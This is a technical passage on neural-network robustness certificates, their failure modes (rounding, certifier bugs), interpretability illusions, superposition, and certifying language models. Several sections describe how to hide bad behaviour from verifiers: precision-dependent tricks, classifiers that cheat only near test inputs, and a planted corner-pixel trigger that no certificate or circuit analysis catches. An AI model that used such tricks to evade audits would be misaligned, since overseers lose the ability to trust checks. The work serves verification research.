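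A certificate doesn't need a perfect distance, however, because it only needs a set of inputs that should all get the same answer. The set can leave out many other inputs that should get that answer too. For a photograph, the versions rotated by up to 5 degrees usually form such a set, as do those changed by up to two grey levels. The theorem therefore rules out a general definition of similarity that is easier to build than the classifier, but it doesn't rule out useful partial definitions.

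### The case for keeping norm balls

Mangal and colleagues think that nobody can formalise semantic similarity in general, so a guarantee has to start from something simpler. They defend norm robustness as a minimum requirement, because a network that fails when every pixel changes by two grey levels is unlikely to withstand an attacker who has more freedom.

Some researchers call norm robustness the bedrock for other kinds of robustness. This is well supported as a claim about methods. For example, verifiers for rotation restrict the angle to a small interval, which is a one-dimensional ball, and then apply the same bound propagation that verifiers use for norm robustness.

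The evidence is more mixed on whether a network that resists small pixel changes also resists other attacks. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which it does, but Gilmer and colleagues' background attack defeated a network with excellent norm robustness. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems, but this does not seem to have happened.

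Even a minimum robustness requirement can reduce accuracy too much. An attacker who may choose any picture can look for one that the network already gets wrong, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that defences which raise the error rate on ordinary pictures make this easier. De Palma's certifiable networks, for example, made more mistakes on unaltered pictures than his network trained against attacks.

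### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is factual and could be tested. To find out whether a radius is too large, researchers could repeat Tramèr and colleagues' experiment on photographs at 2/255 and 8/255, with people trying their best to edit each photograph by hand so that its correct label changes. If almost nobody succeeds, the radius is safe to use as a minimum requirement.

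Researchers could also test whether norm robustness carries over to rotations, patches and altered backgrounds by comparing networks with the same ordinary accuracy but different certified accuracy. Mangal and colleagues' case would be much stronger if the networks with higher certified accuracy consistently did better on these changes, and weaker if they did the same or worse.

The value of a certificate also depends on how often real attacks fall inside its perturbation set, which can be learned only from records of deployed systems. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is right on 95% of unaltered pictures and wrong on every attacked one. De Palma's certifiable networks are right on 81.6% of unaltered pictures and at least 64.4% of those attacked within a radius of 2/255. If all errors are equally bad, the certifiable networks are sure to make fewer of them only when attacks within that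 radius make up more than about 17% of inputs. If an error caused by an attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 2%. Attacks outside the radius, such as knocking over a sign, don't count towards either threshold.

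## How a certificate or an explanation can be wrong

A certificate can be false even when the perturbation set is well chosen. Most robustness proofs assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers, but the computer running the deployed network rounds them. The verifier may also have bugs. Explanations of a network's mechanism can be wrong too, and their errors are often harder to detect.

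### How rounding breaks a proof

Neural networks usually run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Just above 16,777,216, single precision can represent only every second whole number, so the computer rounds everything in between. Suppose a network with one input x computes

h = ReLU(x + 16,777,216), s = h − 16,777,216,

and labels x "high" if s is above 0.5. With real numbers, s equals x, so every x from 0.9 to 1.5 is "high" and the network is provably robust at 1.2 with radius 0.3.

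In single precision, x = 1.2 gives a sum of 16,777,217.2, which the computer rounds to 16,777,218, so s is 2 and the label is "high". But x = 0.9 gives 16,777,216.9, which rounds to 16,777,216, so s is 0 and the label is "low". Although the proof about real numbers is correct, the network people use has an adversarial example within the radius.

A verifier can allow for this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the example, s then lies between 0 and 2, and the proof rightly fails. According to Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition, the verifier PyRAT keeps its bounds sound for rounded arithmetic. But the verifier has to round at least as coarsely as the deployed network. If it used double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, the limits on s would be almost exactly 0.9 and 1.5, and it would issue a false certificate.

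*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses differences in floating-point arithmetic to hide bad behaviour from verifiers. With ω = 16,777,216, the sum ω + 1 − ω is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, if the computer adds from left to right. An attacker can build this sum into a network so that it misbehaves only when the precision differs from the verifier's. The order of addition also matters, because ω − ω + 1 is 1 in either precision.

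Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can also defeat certificates for networks nobody has tampered with. They attacked MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. They darkened a picture until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then used the verifier to find a picture within the radius whose margin was almost zero. Random changes of at most 0.0000002 to parts of that picture were enough to change the label. Different programs for running the same network round differently, so each needed its own adversarial pictures. Zombori and colleagues also showed in 2021 that numerical errors can make exact verifiers issue false certificates.

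Borderline pictures of this kind always exist for a network that is robust somewhere and has more than one output. As a robustly classified picture gradually changes into one with a different output, the lowest margin within the radius goes continuously from positive to negative, so somewhere it is barely above zero. Few ordinary inputs will be that close, so a developer could require the lowest margin to exceed a small allowance, which works if the allowance covers the rounding error. No fixed allowance is enough when an attacker also designs the network, because the attacker can use larger constants to cause larger errors. Jia and Rinard reject ad hoc patches for this reason. They want verifiers to account for rounding in both the verifier and the deployed program, or developers to use quantised networks, which avoid the problem.

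### Rounding in randomised smoothing

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, found a different problem in randomised smoothing, caused by floating-point rounding. Their simplest example is a classifier that takes a number x and returns 1 if (x − a) + a equals x, and 0 otherwise, where a is 210/255, or about 0.82. It would always return 1 in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it returned 1 for practically all of 100,000 noisy copies of a and only 46% of noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5, the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around a. The input 0 is within that radius, but the majority vote there is for the other class.

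Smoothing relies on the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlapping heavily, so that the vote at one indicates the vote at the other. But rounding leaves traces of the original number in its noisy copy. For most brightness levels, Voráček and Hein could find another, at most two grey levels away, such that a noisy copy of one had less than a 99% chance of also being a possible copy of the other. If this holds for 1,536 of a picture's numbers, the chance that a whole noisy copy could have come from either picture is below 0.99^1536, or about one in five million.

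They used this to build a classifier that sorts CIFAR-10 pictures into two groups of classes, with 100% certified accuracy at an l-2 radius of 3 on 1,000 test pictures. Yet each of those pictures had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest firm could add such a classifier to an ordinary network and activate it only near known test pictures, much as car makers programmed diesel engines to recognise emissions tests.

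Voráček and Hein also provide a repaired version of smoothing that is sound in rounded arithmetic, for images and other inputs with a limited number of levels. It takes almost no extra time and assumes only a source of fair coin flips. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to the usual ones, so published results for smoothing are probably close to correct. An auditor should still use the repaired version, because the developer may have a motive to cheat.

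### Bugs in a published certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to get false certificates from the program that Leino and colleagues released for Lipschitz-bounded networks. None of the three depends on an error in the theorem that margin divided by Lipschitz constant gives a safe radius. Voráček and Hein had expected rounding to matter little for such networks, because a small Lipschitz constant keeps errors from growing much.

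One bug could make the estimated Lipschitz constant too low. The program repeatedly multiplied a vector by a layer's weights and rescaled it to length 1, to measure how much the layer can stretch a vector. To avoid dividing by zero, it added a billionth to the length before dividing. When the weights are small, the true length can be less than a billionth, so the vector shrinks at every step, which lowers the estimate.

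To exploit a weakness in a certification program, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an l-2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

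Because of a second bug, the program skipped any class whose score tied with the top one, when it should have compared the top class with every other class. When all the scores were equal, it made no comparisons and certified the output at every radius, even though the margin was zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such a tie.

The remaining flaw was due to rounding. For a network with weights of about 10^−38, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of exactly zero and certified every output at every radius.

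The method would be unsound even with the bugs fixed, because the repeated multiplication approaches the true value from below. Suppose a layer doubles the first of two inputs and leaves the second unchanged, so it can stretch a vector by at most a factor of 2. Starting from the vector (1, 1), the estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997. A certifier that stops at any of these uses a constant that is too small.

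### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each procedure must guarantee, and the verifier checks a proof that the code meets those guarantees. The main guarantee is that if the program certifies a list of scores at radius e, then every input within l-2 distance e of the one that produced those scores gets the same class.

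The new program calculates with exact fractions, which removes rounding from the certifier. It uses Gram iteration to bound how much each layer can stretch a vector. The bound approaches the true value from above, so the program can stop after any round and still have a safe bound. The first bound is the Frobenius norm of the layer's table of weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the layer in the example, it is √5, or 2.24. Multiplying the table by its own transpose squares the stretching factors to 4 and 1. The Frobenius norm is now √17, and its square root gives a better bound of 2.03. Another round gives 2.001.

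The new program is almost as precise as the original. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of test images at an l-2 radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original. It took 17 minutes to compute the Lipschitz bounds, then about 8 milliseconds per output. A CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours and reached a certified accuracy of only 35.95% at a radius of 0.141. The best networks without a verified certifier reach 78.1% at that radius, but the new program can't handle their more advanced designs because it accepts only plain ReLU networks with no added constants.

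The proof assumes some standard mathematical facts, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two properties of matrix norms. Users must also trust Dafny and the hardware. More importantly, the proof describes a network that uses real numbers, while the deployed network still rounds. If rounding changes the scores, the guarantee no longer strictly applies. Tobler and colleagues leave this to future work.

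### Proofs that a separate program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verifier that reports "robust" usually provides no evidence the user can check, so the user has to trust all of its code. It is better for the verifier to output a proof that a small, independent program can check.

For branch and bound, the proof can list the cases and, for each one, the multipliers that show the margin is positive. In the three-neuron example from the explanation of verifiers, the multipliers for the first case are 0.5 and 0.5. The checker confirms that neither is negative and that they give a lower bound of 0.5 on the margin. It then does the same for the other three cases and confirms that the four cases cover the whole perturbation set. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers, so a bug in the search can produce a proof that fails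 the check, but not a false certificate if the checker is correct.

The checker can use exact fractions, and it is short enough to prove correct. Tobler and colleagues follow the same principle when they verify a simple certifier instead of a complicated search. But a proof with millions of cases can be very large. In 2022, Isac and colleagues described a verifier that produces proofs. The organisers of VNN-COMP, the annual competition, hope eventually to require such proofs from every entrant.

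### Wrong answers in the competition

For now, the organisers detect wrong answers mainly through disagreement between verifiers. If one verifier claims a proof and another claims a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the claimed proof is wrong. Some benchmarks also have known answers. The benchmark of networks built from logical formulas has 50 problems with a counterexample and 50 without. SoundnessBench contains only problems with planted counterexamples that attacks struggle to find, so any claimed proof is probably due to a bug.

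The table adds up the organisers' counts of wrong answers for all verifiers in the main track.

| Competition | Wrong answers | Correct and wrong answers | Share wrong | Share wrong without the worst verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, counterexamples must be exact | 62 | 13,174 | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 2025, counterexamples may miss by a millionth | 495 | 13,174 | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| 2026 | 1,135 | 25,515 | 4.4% | 0.7% |

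In 2026, Agate, an unfinished verifier, gave 955 of the wrong answers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one, and PyRAT and Vibecheck gave none.

These figures do not measure how often certificates are false. They include cases where a verifier claimed a counterexample but did not supply a valid one, and they omit false proofs for which nobody found a counterexample. Those undetected false proofs are the most dangerous errors for a user.

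The two rows for 2025 differ because of rounding. The organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the results both with and without a small tolerance. Under the compromise that Ladner and colleagues adopted for 2026, the counterexample's input must satisfy the problem's conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. If the network's output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample gets full points, but the result doesn't count against another verifier that claims a proof. Two opposite answers can therefore both earn points. Ladner and colleagues concede that no rule of this kind can settle borderline cases for every way of running a network.

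### Explanations that fit without being right

Several explanations can fit the same network. In Hadad and colleagues' XOR example, two circuits with no shared components each reproduced the network perfectly. Méloux and colleagues reported in 2025 that several circuits can also reproduce the behaviour of a small trained network, and that one circuit can have several interpretations.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If 1 stands for "true", the neuron computes AND. If 0 stands for "true", it outputs "true" whenever at least one input is "true", so it computes OR. Both descriptions predict the same numbers, so no experiment on the network can decide between them, and someone who only wants to predict the network can use either.

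A worse error is to give an explanation that passes a test but describes a mechanism the network does not use. Suppose the input x is either 1 or −1, and the network has three neurons with values p = x, q = 0 and r = x. Its output is r + 2q, which always equals x because q is always 0. The network does not use p to compute this output.

A researcher might suspect that the sum p + q carries the input to the output. To test this, she runs the network on x = 1 and changes p + q to −1, its value when x is −1, by lowering p and q equally. Each falls by 1, so q becomes −1 and the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1. This matches her explanation, but only because her change gave q a value it never has in normal use. Makelov and colleagues described this kind of illusion in 2023.

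### Criteria for a trustworthy explanation

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that explanations usually lack a ground truth, meaning an established correct answer to compare them with. They propose consistency as a necessary condition for trust. A single method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. Each case z is an input together with the network's output, and the requirement for similar cases is

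if distance(z, z′) < ε, then distance(explanation of z, explanation of z′) < δ.

This resembles local robustness, applied to the explanation instead of the label. Explanation methods that pass should then agree with one another when they have the same goal, such as explaining a particular decision, but they should not give matching explanations for clearly different cases.

Popular methods often fail these tests. Schuster and Boge cite a study of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a decision. Most kinds of map looked very similar for a trained network and for one with random weights, so they could hardly have shown what the trained network had learned. Other studies compared SHAP and LIME, two common methods for estimating how much each input feature contributed to a decision, and found that their results rarely agreed.

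Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistent explanations can still be wrong, and that nobody has measured how well their criteria predict correctness. The criteria may also be too strict for circuits, because two methods that each found a different one of the two XOR circuits would disagree even though both circuits reproduce the network.

### Which errors people can find

A certificate is a precise claim, so a single adversarial example within the radius refutes it. Researchers could therefore demonstrate each of the errors above and identify its cause, and in most cases they also found a fix. Finding an error may still take years. Leino and colleagues published their method in 2021, and the paper describing the flaws in its certifier appeared in 2025.

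Schuster and Boge's complaint about ground truth applies best to methods that only highlight parts of the input. Mechanistic researchers can reply that interventions provide a standard, because an account of a mechanism predicts what changing a particular part will do. In the three-neuron illusion, patching p alone or q alone has no effect, while patching r alone reverses the output. These further tests refute the mistaken explanation as clearly as an adversarial example refutes a certificate.

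This is a good reply, but explanations still lack a standard as definite as the one for certificates. Researchers have to choose which interventions to try, and the first patch in the example shows that a poor choice can mislead them. They also have no agreed rule for how closely a prediction must match the result. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition explained 95% of the variance in the scores, and the method does not determine whether that is enough.

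Schuster and Boge suggest testing their criteria on benchmarks where the correct explanation is known. Researchers could build networks with a known mechanism and count how often each explanation method finds it, much as SoundnessBench uses planted counterexamples to expose faulty verifiers.

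## Whether a certified network is right for the right reasons

A network can be accurate and certifiably robust while relying on something that has nothing to do with the right answer. Mangal and colleagues illustrate this with Leino's 2022 thought experiment, in which one network tells dogs from cats by the animal's appearance. A second network looks for a tennis ball, because balls and dogs often appear together in its training pictures, so it labels a cat with a ball as a dog.

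Mangal and colleagues call a network conceptually sound if it tends to use high-level features that people recognise as appropriate reasons for its outputs. They consider conceptual soundness essential for trust, even when a network otherwise performs well.

### Why soundness requires robustness

One argument holds that a conceptually sound network must be robust. An adversarial change to a picture is, by construction, meaningless to a person. If the change alters the network's output, the network must be using at least one feature that no person would accept as a reason, so it isn't conceptually sound.

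The argument works best for pictures with a clear answer. Even a network with perfect concepts has to switch its answer from 4 to 9 at some point, so a lack of robustness near that point is not evidence against its concepts.

Mangal and colleagues argue only that robustness is necessary, and their example shows why it isn't sufficient. Suppose the second network averages the brightness of the 100 pixels where a ball usually appears, and answers "dog" if the average is above 0.5. The average is 0.8 in pictures with a ball and 0.2 in pictures without one. Changing every pixel by at most ε moves the average by at most ε, so the network is robust on all these pictures at every l-infinity radius below 0.3, which is more than nine times 8/255, the larger of the usual radii for CIFAR-10.

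If every dog in the test set has a ball and no cat does, a network that identifies dogs by looking for a ball can have a certified accuracy of 100%. Anyone choosing between networks by certified accuracy would probably pick it. But the network would also label a cat with a ball "dog", and the certificate for that label could be just as strong as for a correct one. Certified training might encourage such shortcuts, since a prediction based on a large bright patch is easier to certify than one based on the shape of a muzzle.

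### The features a robustness proof depends on

Telling the two networks apart requires finding out which features the proof depends on. *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2023) presents a method for this. A verifier computes an interval for each neuron in the last hidden layer, containing every value the neuron can take over the perturbation set. The paper calls these intervals proof features. A set of proof features is sufficient if the verifier can still prove robustness after all the other neurons in that layer are disconnected from the output.

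With 100 neurons there are 2^100 possible sets, too many to test one by one. The method instead ranks each neuron by the most it could contribute to the margin, which is the size of its weight times the largest absolute value in its interval. It then runs the verifier again with only the top half. If the proof still holds, it discards the bottom half. Otherwise, it keeps the top half for good and searches the bottom half for the other neurons it needs. Each step halves the number of neurons left to consider, so the verifier runs only a few times.

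For example, suppose the margin for "dog" is

3 × ears + muzzle − 0.5 × whiskers + 0.2 × grass − 1,

and the verifier finds these intervals:

| Neuron | Interval | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ears | 1 to 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Muzzle | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Whiskers | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Grass | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 |

The lowest possible margin is 3 + 0.2 − 0.2 + 0 − 1 = 2. With only the ears and muzzle, the lowest margin is 2.2, so the method drops the whiskers and grass. With the ears alone it is 2, so the method drops the muzzle too, and the proof needs only the ears.

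However, the full network still responds to grass and whiskers. Dropping whiskers even made the proof easier, because whiskers count against "dog". A small sufficient set therefore contains enough features for a proof, but the network may also use others.

Banerjee and colleagues applied the method to convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 500 test images for each. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, certified training with CROWN-IBP, and COLT, which combines adversarial and certified training. Networks with ordinary training are hard to certify, so the main comparison used small l-infinity radii, 0.02 for MNIST and 0.2/255 for CIFAR-10. The verifier, DeepZ, uses zonotopes.

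| Training | Digits: proofs (of 500) | Neurons in last hidden layer | Median needed | Photographs: proofs (of 500) | Neurons in last hidden layer | Median needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 297 | 256 | 2 | 255 | 100 | 7 |
| Adversarial | 410 | 1,000 | 3 | 235 | 100 | 3 |
| COLT | 447 | 250 | 6 | 265 | 250 | 4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 482 | 128 | 4 | 265 | 256 | 3 |

A typical proof needs only a handful of neurons, so a person can examine them. To see what the most important neuron responds to, Banerjee and colleagues averaged how strongly each pixel affects it across 100 random images from the perturbation set. They counted pixels on the object as meaningful and background pixels as spurious.

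In the ordinary networks, the top neuron responded to parts of the object but also to several areas of background. Adversarial training removed much of the response to the background. CROWN-IBP removed most of it too, but the top neuron did not respond to some meaningful parts of the object. COLT gave the best balance, keeping more of the object while filtering out the background. Training digit networks at a radius of 0.3 instead of 0.1 made the top neuron respond to fewer pixels.

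The loss of meaningful features may partly explain why certifiably trained networks misclassify so many ordinary photographs. This fault differs from relying on a tennis ball to recognize a dog, since a network that ignores the dog's ears may still use its muzzle.

These findings come from looking at maps for representative pictures, without counting how often each pattern occurred. The networks also came from different projects and had different designs, so training may not be the only cause of the differences. And background isn't always spurious. The blank area on the left of a 3 distinguishes it from an 8, so a good digit classifier should respond to it. The choice of verifier matters less, since on the robustly trained networks DeepZ and plain interval bounds agreed on the top neuron in at least 97.9% of the cases that both could prove.

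Even so, the method could reveal that the ball network relies on the ball, because the map for every dog picture would highlight it. The method can't yet do this for large photographs, because it only works on networks that verifiers can handle.

### Are adversarial changes really meaningless?

Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarially trained networks rely more on features people recognise. In the same year, Ilyas and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, arguing that networks use non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on ordinary pictures but don't survive small changes.

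*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) restates an earlier definition of a useful feature. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is at least some positive number. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' classification problem are useful in this sense, but an attacker can make them misleading by reversing the sign of the average.

Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures to make a network mislabel them, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with those wrong labels. The new network classified unaltered pictures correctly, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

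If so, Mangal and colleagues go too far in calling adversarial changes meaningless. The changes mean nothing to people, but they contain patterns that predict the label. The argument still holds, because conceptual soundness requires features that people accept as reasons. But relying on these patterns is then much like relying on the tennis ball, which also predicts the label in the data.

### Superposition as a cause of adversarial examples

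More recent work looks for the cause inside the network. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i (of length 1), a later layer that looks for feature j along its direction gets

a_j + the sum over all other features i of a_i × (v_i · v_j),

where v_i · v_j measures the overlap between the two directions.

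Suppose every other feature overlaps with "dog" by 0.1, and the network treats "dog" as present if the total exceeds 0.5. An ordinary picture of something else might contain two other features at strength 1, which gives 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2, below the threshold. An attacker who raises 60 unrelated features to 0.1 gets 60 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.6, and the network detects a dog.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could test only the second effect, because nobody knows how to change superposition directly in a real network. They measured superposition indirectly, by how well a sparse autoencoder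 could reconstruct the network's activations, and found that reconstruction was better for robust versions. In the network's last stage, attacked pictures also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as ordinary ones.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task whose true label they could recalculate after any change to an input. They could predict the direction of the attacks almost exactly from how the features overlapped. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the features no longer overlapped and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but have not shown that it is necessary. In image classifiers for CIFAR-10, the overlaps predicted the attacks well when the last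 hidden layer had two dimensions (correlation of 0.89) but poorly when it had ten (0.16).

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training makes networks drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to represent in superposition. A toy network learned to reconstruct 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 weak ones. This links the two explanations, but the experiment defined non-robust features as weak ones, which are the easiest for an attacker to overwhelm.

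Robustness doesn't always come from reducing superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated how many neurons a layer would need to represent its features without overlap. Adversarial training as much as doubled this number on tasks with two classes and lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Larger networks were also more likely to gain features.

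Less superposition may not make a network's computation easier to trace either. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested this on two copies of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. One copy had further ordinary training and the other had adversarial training on the same text. Both were over 99% accurate at completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. Elimadi measured how many of the model's 32,491 internal connections a circuit needed to recover a given share of this behaviour.

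| Share of behaviour recovered | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model was at least as easy to explain as the robust one when a rough account was enough. But an account that recovers 95% of the behaviour needed only an eighth as many connections for the robust model as for the ordinary one. The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other robust models and with a second collection of text. This is encouraging for anyone who wants models to be both robust and understandable, though the evidence comes from one simple task in a small model.

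These studies used adversarial training, which provides no certificates. Certified training may have different effects. Banerjee and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this, since CROWN-IBP also removed features that people would want a network to use.

### A planted trigger that no certificate detects

Suppose an attacker adds one neuron to a digit classifier:

t = ReLU(sum of nine pixels in one corner − 8).

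The altered network adds 100 × t to the score for "7". On ordinary digits the corner is black, so the nine pixels sum to 0. Within an l-infinity radius of 0.1 they sum to at most 0.9, so t is 0 for every picture in the perturbation set. The altered network and the original therefore give identical scores throughout the set, so every certificate for the original also holds for the altered one.

A white square in the corner makes the sum 9 and adds 100 to the score for "7". Running a verifier on each input at run time doesn't catch the error. If each pixel of the marked picture changes by at most 0.1, the sum is still at least 8.1, so the network adds at least 10. If, before this addition, no other score ever exceeds the score for "7" by as much as 10, the network is robustly wrong and a complete verifier will certify its answer.

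Certification would expose the trigger only if the perturbation set included the square, as a set of all three-by-three-pixel patches would. An l-infinity radius would have to exceed 0.89 to include it, and a radius that large would let an attacker replace almost the entire picture.

Someone reading the weights could notice a neuron that connects nine corner pixels to a single digit. But many researchers find circuits by switching off neurons on ordinary pictures. They would leave this one out of the circuit, because switching it off changes nothing on those pictures. A careful attacker could also spread the trigger over many neurons. Understanding the mechanism helps here only if it includes the parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

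### An explanation that misses a nearby failure

The opposite problem arises when researchers understand only part of how a network works. Suppose the margin for "dog" is c + r. The part they understand, c, is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The rest, r, is a sum of 3,000 pixel values, each multiplied by 0.02 or −0.02, and it averages zero. If the pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, r has a standard deviation of about 0.11. With equal numbers of dogs and cats, c accounts for about 99% of the variance in the margin. Removing r barely affects accuracy, while removing c destroys it, so an explanation based on c alone passes the usual tests.

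An attacker who changes each pixel by 8/255 in the worst direction can lower r by 0.02 × 0.0314 × 3,000, or about 1.88. The margin for a typical dog picture then falls from 1 to −0.88, and the network classifies it as a cat even if c hasn't changed. A sound verifier would not have certified the picture. A verified circuit would also have prevented the mistake, because the proof has to cover r throughout the region.

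GPT-2 Small is the nearest real example. In 2023, researchers described the circuit it uses to complete sentences with the right name. When Elimadi tested the ordinarily trained copy, small adversarial changes to the numbers that represent words increased the loss by 1.642, so the typical probability of the correct next word fell about fivefold. Elimadi measured this on general text, so it doesn't establish that the circuit itself fails, but knowing the circuit did not reveal how fragile the model is.

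*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that the active features found by tools such as sparse autoencoders can change substantially on adversarial inputs. The model may be computing something different on those inputs, so the change isn't always a tool error. The paper also points out that an attack shows only that the overlap between the old and new features can fall at least as far as it did in that attack. Guaranteeing that an explanation based on these features is stable would require a lower bound on the overlap, much as a robustness certificate requires a lower bound on the margin.

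The table compares a certificate from a deterministic verifier with an explanation that researchers have tested by intervention but not proved.

| | Local robustness certificate | Mechanistic explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim made | The output is the same throughout the perturbation set | Particular parts of the network produce a behaviour in a particular way |
| Inputs covered | Every input in the set, and none outside it | Potentially all inputs, but with direct evidence only for those tested |
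| Unspecified failures | Missed, unless they change the output within the set | Sometimes found, if researchers examine the relevant parts |
| Direction of error | Too cautious, apart from bugs and rounding | Either too favourable or too pessimistic |
| Cost | From one run of the network to hours of computing, often with lower accuracy from certified training | Mostly researchers' time, with complete accounts only for very small networks |
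| Who can check it | Anyone with the weights and a trusted checker, if the verifier supplies a proof | Specialists who can alter the network's internal values, with no agreed pass mark |

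## Whether certificates reach large language models

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a local robustness certificate for a frontier language model (one of the most capable of its time). Researchers have certified small text classifiers and filters that screen prompts. They have also bounded the probability that a language model's answers to one fixed prompt meet a given condition.

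Training on human feedback hasn't removed the need for such guarantees. Mangal and colleagues point out that models with extensive feedback training still produce harmful answers when an attacker adds a suitable string of gibberish to the end of the request.

### Why text is harder than pictures

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers called a word vector. Unlike a pixel's brightness, text cannot change gradually from "good" to "great". Researchers can still certify a ball around a word's vector, but if the ball contains no other word's vector, the certificate covers no alternative text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that Gaussian noise is also a poor fit for discrete text.

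Distances between sentences don't track meaning well either. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* suggests the Levenshtein distance, which counts the characters one must replace, insert or delete to turn one text into another. Changing "the drug is now safe" to "the drug is not safe" takes one edit, while changing "movie" to "film" takes five.

Local robustness is also hard to apply to a chatbot's output. It requires the same label for every nearby input, but a chatbot usually picks each token at random according to its probability, so it can answer the same prompt in different ways. Even if it always picked the most likely token, a long answer would be hard to certify. If a verifier could certify 99% of token choices, independently of one another, it would fully certify only about 0.7% of 500-token answers. For many of the rest, a small change to the prompt might change only the wording,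 and harmlessly.

Attention in transformers adds another difficulty. It replaces each word's vector with a weighted average over all the words, and the weights depend on products of vectors that all change with the input. In a simplified version, three words have the numbers 0, a and −a. In the average for one word, each word's weight is proportional to e raised to the product of the two words' numbers. The first word's average is then 0. Raising its number from 0 to 0.001 moves the average to about 0.067 if a is 10, and to about 6.7 if a is 100. The effect keeps growing with a, so no single Lipschitz constant covers all inputs.

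### Replacing words with synonyms

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues certified small networks that label film reviews positive or negative. An attacker may replace every word in a review with any of up to eight similar words, as long as the result is still plausible English. A typical review then has about 10^31 versions.

For each word, Jia and colleagues take the smallest box that contains its vector and those of all its substitutes. If "good" is (0.8, 0.3) and its substitutes "great" and "fine" are (0.9, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4), the box runs from 0.6 to 0.9 in the first coordinate and from 0.3 to 0.5 in the second. They then use interval arithmetic to propagate the boxes through the network, and certified training to keep the intervals narrow.

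Their best network had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and an accuracy under attack of 75.0%, so the bounds were nearly exact. Its ordinary accuracy was 81%, compared with 89% for a normally trained network. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds.

A simpler defence would give all similar words the same vector. Jia and colleagues found that this would merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good" and "bad", because chains of near-synonyms connect them.

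The interval method did not work on larger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the intervals become too loose to use on BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text.

### Verifying small transformers

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verifier for transformers, which proves that a classifier's label stays the same while the vectors of one or two words move within a ball. On restaurant and shop reviews, the average l-2 radius it could prove for one word fell from 0.483 with one layer to 0.072 with three. The nearest word that changed the label was about 1 away at both depths.

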